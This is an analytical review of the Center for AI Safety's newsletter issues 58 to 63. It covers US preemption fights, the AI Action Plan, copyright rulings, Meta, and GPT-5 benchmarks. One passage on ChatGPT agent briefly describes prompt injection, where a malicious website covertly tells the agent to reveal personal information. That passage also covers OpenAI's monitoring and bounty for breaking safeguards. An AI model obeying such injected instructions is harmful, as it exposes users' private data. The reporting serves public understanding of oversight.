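# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, July to September 2025

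## The newsletter, its publisher and the six issues

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free periodical about developments in artificial intelligence, written for people outside the field. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since April 2023. Between July and September 2025, CAIS published six issues, numbers 58 to 63. During that quarter, the US Senate rejected a plan to limit state AI laws, the EU published a code of practice for companies that build large models, and the White House issued an AI strategy. OpenAI released GPT-5, and California's legislature passed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk from AI.

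Each issue opens with the words "No technical background required" and then covers one to three stories in some detail. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* has only one, on GPT-5. Sentences in bold give the main points, so readers can skim. After the stories comes "In Other News", a list of one-line links. From issue 59 onwards, the list is sorted under Government, Industry and Civil Society. The audio version of issue 62 lasts a little over ten minutes. Longterm Wiki's *AI safety newsletter on Big Tech backing super PAC* preserves part of that issue's page as it stood in March 2026, when CAIS advertised over 44,000 subscribers.

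Corin Katzke wrote the newsletter in this period. The web feed of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) names him on all six issues and confirms the dates below. The page for issue 62 also names Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS.

| Issue | Date (2025) | Analysed stories |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3 July | Senate removes the state-law moratorium; two judges rule on AI training and copyright |
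| 59 | 15 July | EU code of practice; Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 60 | 31 July | America's AI Action Plan; ChatGPT agent and Mathematical Olympiad gold |
| 61 | 12 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 62 | 27 August | $100 million pro-industry political fund (a super PAC); Meta's chatbot policies and reorganisation; China turns against Nvidia's H20 chips |
| 63 | 24 September | California's SB 53 passes the legislature |

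In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Katzke announced that he was leaving for law school, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised for a new writer. CAIS was still advertising on 16 October, when it published issue 64 under its own name alone. Laura Hiscott had taken over by June 2026. CAIS credits issue 86, published on 24 November 2026, to her and Hendrycks.

### Two judges on copyright

In late June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta in lawsuits brought by writers whose books the companies had used without permission to train language models. Both companies relied on fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. But the judges, William Alsup in Anthropic's case and Vince Chhabria in Meta's, gave reasons that are hard to reconcile.

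A court tests fair use against four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. According to Katzke in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*, the judges agreed on everything except the market. They found that the purpose and the amount taken favour the company, because training is a highly transformative use and reasonably requires the whole text. The nature of the work favours the authors, because the books were expressive works.

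In assessing the effect on the market, Alsup found that Anthropic's model Claude had produced no duplicates or knockoffs of the books, because Anthropic had added guardrails against reproducing them. The authors also feared an "explosion" of machine-written competition. Alsup held that copyright law does not cover that kind of harm, just as it would not cover a complaint about schools teaching children to write well.

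Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was badly wrong because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity otherwise needed. If those works ruin the market for the books used to train the model, he reasoned, the copying will be illegal "in many circumstances". Meta won only because these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and presented no evidence of such damage.

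The main question is whether market harm means only substitutes for a particular author's text, or any competition that the copying makes possible. Tradition supports Alsup's position, since copyright has never protected novelists from competition by other novelists. Chhabria seems to have the stronger argument about scale, because a market can collapse under many competitors even if each is lawful on its own. But his theory is much harder to use in court. An author would have to show that sales fell, that a given model caused the fall, and presumably that copying the books contributed to it.

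Katzke called Chhabria's ruling "the opposite conclusion", which overstates the difference, given that Meta won. He also suggested that Alsup's order might have served as precedent had Chhabria not disagreed. A trial judge's order can persuade other judges but does not bind them, so the question would have stayed open anyway. He predicted that higher courts would settle it, starting with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above both judges.

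In Anthropic's case, Alsup had held that scanning print books the company bought was fair use, but he did not extend that finding to the millions of volumes it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The piracy claims were heading for trial when Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle them for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The settlement removed the authors' reason to appeal and left Alsup's view of training as the opinion of one trial judge. In Meta's case, Chhabria's ruling left in place a narrower claim that the company had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them. Katzke did not mention the Anthropic settlement in issue 63, published less than three weeks after the news.

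### Meta's new division and its chatbots

The newsletter followed Meta more closely that summer than any company except OpenAI. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data for AI models, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division that combined all of Meta's AI groups. In *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, Katzke collected reports of what Meta was paying to staff the division. Reuters had reported offers of up to $100 million to people at OpenAI, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put a typical package for leaders at about $200 million over four years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic raised pay in response. By late August Meta was reorganising again. Wang split the division into four groups, dissolved a team called AGI Foundations, and required his personal approval for any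 new hire or transfer.

Katzke did not tell readers that Wang had written a paper with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, is promoted in the closing lines of all six issues. Scale AI also worked with CAIS to build Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Nothing in the story reads like a favour to Wang, but a newspaper would normally have disclosed the connection.

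Issue 62 covered a Reuters report on an internal Meta policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, including calling a child's body a work of art. Meta had approved the rules internally and put them into force, but removed the passages when Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry, and a bipartisan group of senators demanded that Meta publish its revised policies and ban romantic exchanges with minors. Campaigners soon linked the policy to Meta's election spending, as in Demand Progress' *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids*.

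Katzke and Hendrycks concluded that Meta's ambitions were outpacing both its internal controls and outside oversight. The facts they reported support the claim about outside oversight, which began only after a news agency prompted it. They give less support to the claim about internal controls, because Meta's internal process reviewed and approved these rules. That was a failure of judgement, and the story contains no evidence that haste or the race for superintelligence had much to do with it.

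### What the publisher wants

That verdict on Meta is typical of the newsletter, which summarizes the news, usually fairly, and then gives an opinion in the last paragraphs without labeling it as one.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* covered America's AI Action Plan. Katzke listed the plan's safety measures and called them "a great step in the right direction". But he judged the plan's premise that the United States must dominate AI or lose its benefits to be misleading, or at least underdeveloped, because general-purpose technologies spread. Electricity and the internet helped people far beyond the countries that led their development. He linked to a scholarly book in support. His next claim is weaker, because he stated as fact, without a source, that the "real motivation" behind Washington's talk of a race is the balance of power with China. He ended by urging the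 government to manage the race, linking that advice to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

The other example is a sentence in issue 59. After explaining the EU's code of practice, Katzke added that because the leading companies would very likely comply with it, winning similar legislation in the United States "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". This is advice to a movement about where to focus its effort, written in the same flat tone as the summary of the code's chapters.

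This is consistent with the aims of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which pays for the newsletter. On its home page, titled *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, CAIS describes its work as safety research, building up the field of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards. Its terms of use (Center for AI Safety, 2025) state that it is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a kind of American charity that may lobby only within limits. A recruitment notice on the job board Jobera more bluntly calls CAIS a "research and advocacy organization" that does policy work alongside a sister organisation in Washington.

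The sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of three groups that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI catastrophes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. (In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help to write it.) Other groups sponsored SB 53, the bill that followed. Katzke's story in issue 63 calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. "Weaker" is fair, because SB 1047 required specific safety controls while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. But the story does not mention that the publisher's own affiliate co-sponsored the vetoed bill.

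The links at the end of each issue lean the same way, though less than one might expect. Four of the seven Civil Society items in issue 63 lead to AI Frontiers, a commentary site that CAIS promotes in every issue. In one of the four, Hendrycks answers critics of his proposal for deterrence between AI powers, but in another, Ben Brooks argues against keeping frontier AI behind paywalls. Issue 58's list begins with a piece by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who argue that nuclear analogies, which *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on heavily, are the wrong way to think about governing AI.

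The balance may have shifted since. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety devoted one of the main stories in issue 74 to its own paper on how rivals might turn an organisation's AI systems against it. The story explains the paper's argument clearly, quotes no critics and ends by recommending the full text. In the same issue, the story about a papal encyclical on AI reports objections from several sides.

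### Terms the issues take for granted

Katzke wrote for beginners but used some AI policy terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and each law sets its own. The EU's AI Act applies its safety and security duties to models whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic).

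Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that explains how the company will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Some call theirs a responsible scaling policy. A developer may also publish a system card when it releases a model, which reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, shows how a framework and a system card fit together. The agent could operate its own virtual computer, make purchases and connect to a user's email and calendar. In the system card, OpenAI warned that a malicious website could covertly give the agent instructions, such as to reveal personal information, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI also treated the agent as its first system with a "high" biological and chemical risk. Under the company's framework, that rating means a system could meaningfully help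 non-experts create known biological or chemical threats. In response, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, set up constant automatic monitoring, and offered a reward to researchers who could break the safeguards. As is usual with system cards, this was OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Contests for people can also be used to score and compare models. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google's specialised mathematics systems had reached the silver-medal standard the year before.

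An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release, so people who worry about misuse consider open release separately from access through a company's servers.

CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. It is unrelated to CAIS. Preemption is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The state-law moratorium was the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Its backers later softened it to a condition on federal money.

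## The state-law moratorium and America's AI Action Plan

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. Katzke covered the last few days of the fight in issue 58, *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium*.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes. But the Byrd Rule bars policy provisions that have little effect on federal spending or revenue from these bills. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken that rule, so the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz of Texas chairs, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose federal funds for expanding broadband.

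Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian who advises the Senate on its rules, then judged that the condition could cover only the bill's $500 million in new broadband money, not the $42.45 billion that Congress had already appropriated. That left an average of about $10 million at stake per state. Katzke pointed out that some states might have given up the money to keep their laws.

Cruz also had trouble securing votes. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, were expected to offer an amendment removing the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the original version, worked out a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws protecting people online. She abandoned it after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and others reportedly contacted her. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to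 Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium, says she had switched sides by the end of Monday 30 June. She, Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins sponsored an amendment to remove the whole provision, and the Senate passed it at about 4:30 the next morning, with Cruz voting in favour.

In issue 63, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Katzke wrote that Cruz had "narrowly failed", which is true in one sense despite the 99-1 vote. Senators had no reason to stand by a provision that had already lost, so the final tally is a poor guide to how close it came. The position before Blackburn switched is a better measure. Republicans held 53 seats, and removing the provision took 51 votes, so the Democrats and their allies needed four Republicans. Hawley, Collins and Blackburn would have given them three, one too few.

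Still, the version that came close to passing was the weaker one, with a five-year term, exemptions and $500 million at stake, while Katzke's phrase refers to the ten-year moratorium. He had also reported in issue 58 that a version that survived the Senate might have failed in the House, where Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie opposed it. "Narrowly" is a fair description of the last weekend in the Senate, but it overstates how close the plan as a whole came to passing.

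### What would replace state law

The best argument for preemption is that the strictest large state tends to set AI rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislature. This happens because a developer trains one model to sell everywhere and can't easily make a different one for each state. Conflicting laws make the problem worse, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counts 1,093 AI-related bills across all 50 states in that year's session. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the burden, but a handful of incompatible laws would be enough to cause the problem.

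Supporters also worried about China. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI" (Fortune, 2025).

Opponents replied that Congress was proposing to remove protections without replacing them. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC called the ban misguided, "especially with no federal rules in place". Ten years would be a very long time in AI to go without state or federal rules. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, try different approaches, and learn from the results.

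The two sides disagree mostly about what would replace state law. Avoiding a patchwork of state laws is a good reason to have one set of rules, but not to have no rules at all, which is roughly what the moratorium offered. On that point the opponents had the better case in 2025. The argument about China is different, because it is an argument for light rules whoever writes them.

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House revived preemption by trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, with Trump's public support, but they gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and again used broadband money as leverage. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck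 them down.

In June 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released the first serious proposal for a replacement, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but keep state laws on how people use or deploy AI. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The leading developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

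Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling" and left states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

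Steinhauser's test is a good one, and the draft does better on it than he acknowledged. He complained that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. But many of those state laws regulate the use of AI, and the draft would leave them in place unless courts read "development" broadly. Carson's objection is harder to answer, because three years is long enough for new dangers to appear in how companies train models. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

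By September 2026 senators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for stronger federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on the talks between Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. A year earlier, Cruz had wanted to override state laws without a federal standard.

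The negotiators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely route to action that year. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. According to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs.

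Congress had passed no law preempting state AI regulation by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. If one comes, the industry will probably have to accept more regulation in exchange for preemption than it would have in 2025. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

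### Leading the Future

Eight weeks after the Senate vote, some of the moratorium's supporters turned to elections. The lead story in issue 62 was the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by more than $100 million. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Longterm Wiki lists Leading the Future's backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the ten-year moratorium, according to Fortune.

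The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Fairshake had shown that a rich industry can make politicians wary of opposing it, even if few voters care about the issue. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework that would create jobs, protect children and beat China. Those goals are popular, but they leave open how strict the national rules would be.

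By April 2026 the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders supplied all of the $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter. The group now had organised opponents. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, received $20 million from Anthropic. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that no candidates were clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

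The election seems to have gone badly for Leading the Future. The Center for AI Safety published issue 85 on 10 November under the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". Many of these candidates may have won for reasons other than AI, since Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that it was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

### The Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the moratorium's defeat. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, grouped into three pillars. The first is to accelerate innovation, largely by removing regulation and getting government and business to adopt AI. The second is to build infrastructure,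 with faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The third is to lead in international diplomacy and security, by exporting American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

In issue 60, the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Action Plan*, Katzke praised a "surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" and listed eight of the plan's policy headings. The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, shows that the commitments under them vary a great deal in strength:

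- **Interpretability.** The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would lead a programme to understand how models work inside, control them and make them harder to attack.
- **Evaluations.** CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, "in partnership with" their developers.
- **Incident response.** Federal agencies would add AI failures to their existing plans for cybersecurity emergencies.
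- **Chip location.** Agencies would "explore" using features that show where an advanced chip is, in order to catch smuggling.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this.

Only the biosecurity item is written as a binding rule, and it applies to research institutions. None of these items would oblige a frontier developer to do anything. Katzke wrote that the plan "proposes location verification for AI chips", but the plan only promises to explore it. He still seems right that the plan as a whole was much better than the administration's earlier rhetoric had suggested.

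He then raised five concerns, the first about state law. The plan would keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome" regulations, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. As Katzke noted, this was milder than Cruz's moratorium, but companies and legislators will disagree about which laws are burdensome. It was also much the same funding condition that the Senate had just voted down, except that agencies could impose it without a vote. Katzke left out a related recommendation, that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with its powers.

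His second concern was the plan's idea of "ideological bias". The plan called for models that pursue objective truth, and for the government's voluntary guide to AI risk to drop its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Katzke liked the goal of objectivity but thought officials could use it to impose their own ideology.

He was more relaxed about open-weight models. He wrote that encouraging companies to release dangerous ones would be bad policy, but that the plan's specific measures mostly gave academics access to computing power. That's largely accurate, though the plan also included a campaign to get small businesses to use open models.

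The fourth concern was exports. The plan proposed selling the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American alliance. Katzke worried that dangerous capabilities would reach malicious actors unless the buyers had strong security. He didn't mention that the plan requires export deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". But the plan doesn't specify those requirements, so his worry still partly applies.

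### The race argument

Katzke's last concern was the plan's premise that the United States is in a race. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the opening quotation from Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will greatly increase the wealth and military power of whoever leads in it.
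2. Other countries will come to depend on the leader's technology. If America doesn't supply its allies, China will.
3. So America must dominate AI or lose its benefits.
4. American companies move fastest when the government regulates them lightly.
5. The government should therefore remove rules, speed up construction and export American systems.

Katzke's point that technologies like electricity spread across borders counts against the third step's claim about prosperity. It works less well against the claim about military power, which depends on who is ahead. It hardly affects the second step. If AI is going to spread anyway, the question of whose AI spreads becomes more important, and America's AI Action Plan answers it. The fourth step needs a separate defence, since a country can want to win a race and still want its companies to secure their models against theft.

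Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within American export limits, but the Trump administration restricted its sale to China in April 2025. The administration reversed that decision in July, and Katzke noted in issue 60 that Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer. Days after the reversal, the Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. The administration defended the sales by arguing that Chinese developers who rely on American chips stay dependent on America. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get them addicted.

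Issue 62 reported that China had turned against the chips after Lutnick's remarks, and by issue 63 China's internet regulator had banned companies from buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in November 2025 that large orders had never materialised and that H20 sales had come to about $50 million in the latest quarter, out of total revenue of $57 billion. So it is hard to make a rival dependent on you when it can see what you are doing. Allies may be more willing to become dependent, and the plan's case for exports was about them. The episode is awkward for Katzke as well, because a government that can keep chips out can also slow the spread of a technology that he compared to electricity.

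Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company was restarting H200 production for China, according to issue 70 of the newsletter, *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict chip exports to China instead. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July 2026 that three bills to do so were set to go into the Senate's defence bill.

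Chinese open-weight models are a better test because customers are free to choose. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. One company is weak evidence, but the example supports both Katzke's claim that a country can benefit from AI that a rival developed and the administration's claim that buyers will turn to Chinese systems if those are good enough. The Action Plan's remedy was to support American open models, a policy Katzke had listed among his concerns.

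The plan's safety measures advanced where they needed only the cooperation of willing companies, but the one with real enforcement was delayed. Evaluation progressed the most. CAISI published tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Nvidia developed software that can report a chip's location, but it lets customers decide whether to install it. On biosecurity, the White House missed its own August 2025 deadline for revising the rules on screening DNA orders.

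### The White House Accord

The administration took the same voluntary approach to its largest safety initiative. On 29 September 2026, the day that Semafor reported the stalled Senate talks, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the same promises and added that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

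The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
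| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This goes further than anything the Action Plan asked of frontier developers, but it is much weaker than the June House draft, which would have made audits a legal duty. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for completing the audit.

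## How much progress GPT-5 showed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Five days later, in issue 61 of the newsletter, Katzke judged it the best model available in most respects. He didn't consider it a major advance over its competitors or OpenAI's other recent models, and he didn't think anyone should have expected one.

The name GPT-5 covers two models. One is an improved version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and answers quickly. The other is a reasoning model, a successor to OpenAI's o3. It works through a problem in steps before answering, which takes longer but helps with mathematics and code. In ChatGPT, software called a router chooses between them for each prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests like "think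 hard about this". Developers who pay for direct access get the reasoning model without the router.

GPT-5's published scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI ran its benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience, but someone with a simple question would often have got the fast model.

### Checking the scores

These figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-4.1 is an older model without reasoning.

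| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge, no tools) | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| FActScore (factual errors, lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

Katzke wrote that GPT-5 set a new record on Humanity's Last Exam. But in issue 60 he had reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent without tools, so GPT-5 came second on that version of the test. He did say that Grok 4 was ahead on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which test abstract pattern recognition.

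*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* puts GPT-5 only 0.4 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5 percent, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 problems because their reference solutions didn't run reliably on its systems. Counting those as failures would cut GPT-5's score to about 71.5 percent. Passing the benchmark's tests also doesn't mean a fix is good enough to use. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote.

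The biggest improvement reported in issue 61 is in hallucinations, where a model presents falsehoods as fact. Katzke reported that GPT-5's reasoning model hallucinated in 1.6 percent of difficult health conversations, compared with 12.9 percent for o3. OpenAI's tests on general factual questions show a similar fall. But o3 was unusually error-prone. GPT-4.1 made far fewer mistakes than o3 on FActScore, and it roughly tied with GPT-5 on two other factual tests. So part of GPT-5's gain seems to have come from fixing a problem that OpenAI's reasoning models had introduced.

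Katzke wrote that GPT-5's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, was 256,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with about 8,000 for GPT-4. Developers got 400,000 tokens, with 272,000 for input and 128,000 for output. He also wrote that GPT-5 was no better than o3 on several coding benchmarks, which he didn't name. GPT-5 did better than o3 on all three coding benchmarks that OpenAI listed for developers.

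### Consolidation, slowdown or trend

Katzke called GPT-5 a "consolidation" of features that OpenAI had added since GPT-4. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it couldn't search the web, reason at length before answering, generate images or read a long document. OpenAI released each improvement when it was ready, because its competitors were doing the same, so little in GPT-5 came as a surprise. Only people who expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had reason to be disappointed.

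Sceptics saw the launch as a sign that progress was slowing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, called GPT-5 overhyped and underwhelming. Milmo and Kerr (2025), in *‘It’s missing something’*, reported warnings from experts that the hype might be ahead of the science. The sceptics had some good evidence. OpenAI had advertised "a significant leap in intelligence", but GPT-5 beat o3 by only 2.4 points on GPQA. OpenAI would presumably have given the GPT-5 name to a much stronger model if it had had one.

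OpenAI did have a stronger model, at least in mathematics. An experimental model that could reason for hours at a time won a gold medal at the July Olympiad, but OpenAI kept that model separate from GPT-5. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by then, so its default model had to be cheap to run.

ChatGPT agent, from the same month, is another reason not to judge progress by GPT-5 alone. According to issue 60, the agent scored 23 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 41.6 percent with a browser and code execution. Tools added far more than the step from o3 to GPT-5 did. OpenAI also reported that the agent did better than people nearly half the time on an internal test of economically important tasks. Katzke called that "an incredible claim that has yet to be reproduced".

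METR's data supported the view that GPT-5 was on trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon".

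METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, but only 26 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. The horizon of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. At that rate of growth, the horizon doubles every six or seven months, close to the seven-month doubling time METR had found for models since 2019. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that recent progress may have been faster than the long-term trend.

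These measurements are rough. In November 2025, METR tested the successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it "on-trend". It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for that model, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was speeding them up.

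Much of this dispute is about whether to compare GPT-5 with o3 or with GPT-4. Katzke preferred GPT-4, and by that standard GPT-5 looks like a step change. But neither comparison shows whether progress is slowing, because that depends on both the size of the gain and the time it took. Steady, fast progress would produce both a small gain over o3 in four months and a huge gain over GPT-4 in 29 months. METR's measure is better because it compares many models on one scale over time, and in August 2025 it showed no sign of a slowdown.

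Sceptics could still argue that the trend was about to end. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and learn from the results. Companies had scaled this up very quickly from a small base, which they could only do once. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no such acceleration on an index built from a coding test that had received little attention in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the gains were uneven, but it doesn't show that they were about to stop.

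### Tests built by CAIS

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported that GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 58 percent on a new scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The scale comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its current version gives GPT-5 a score of 57 percent.

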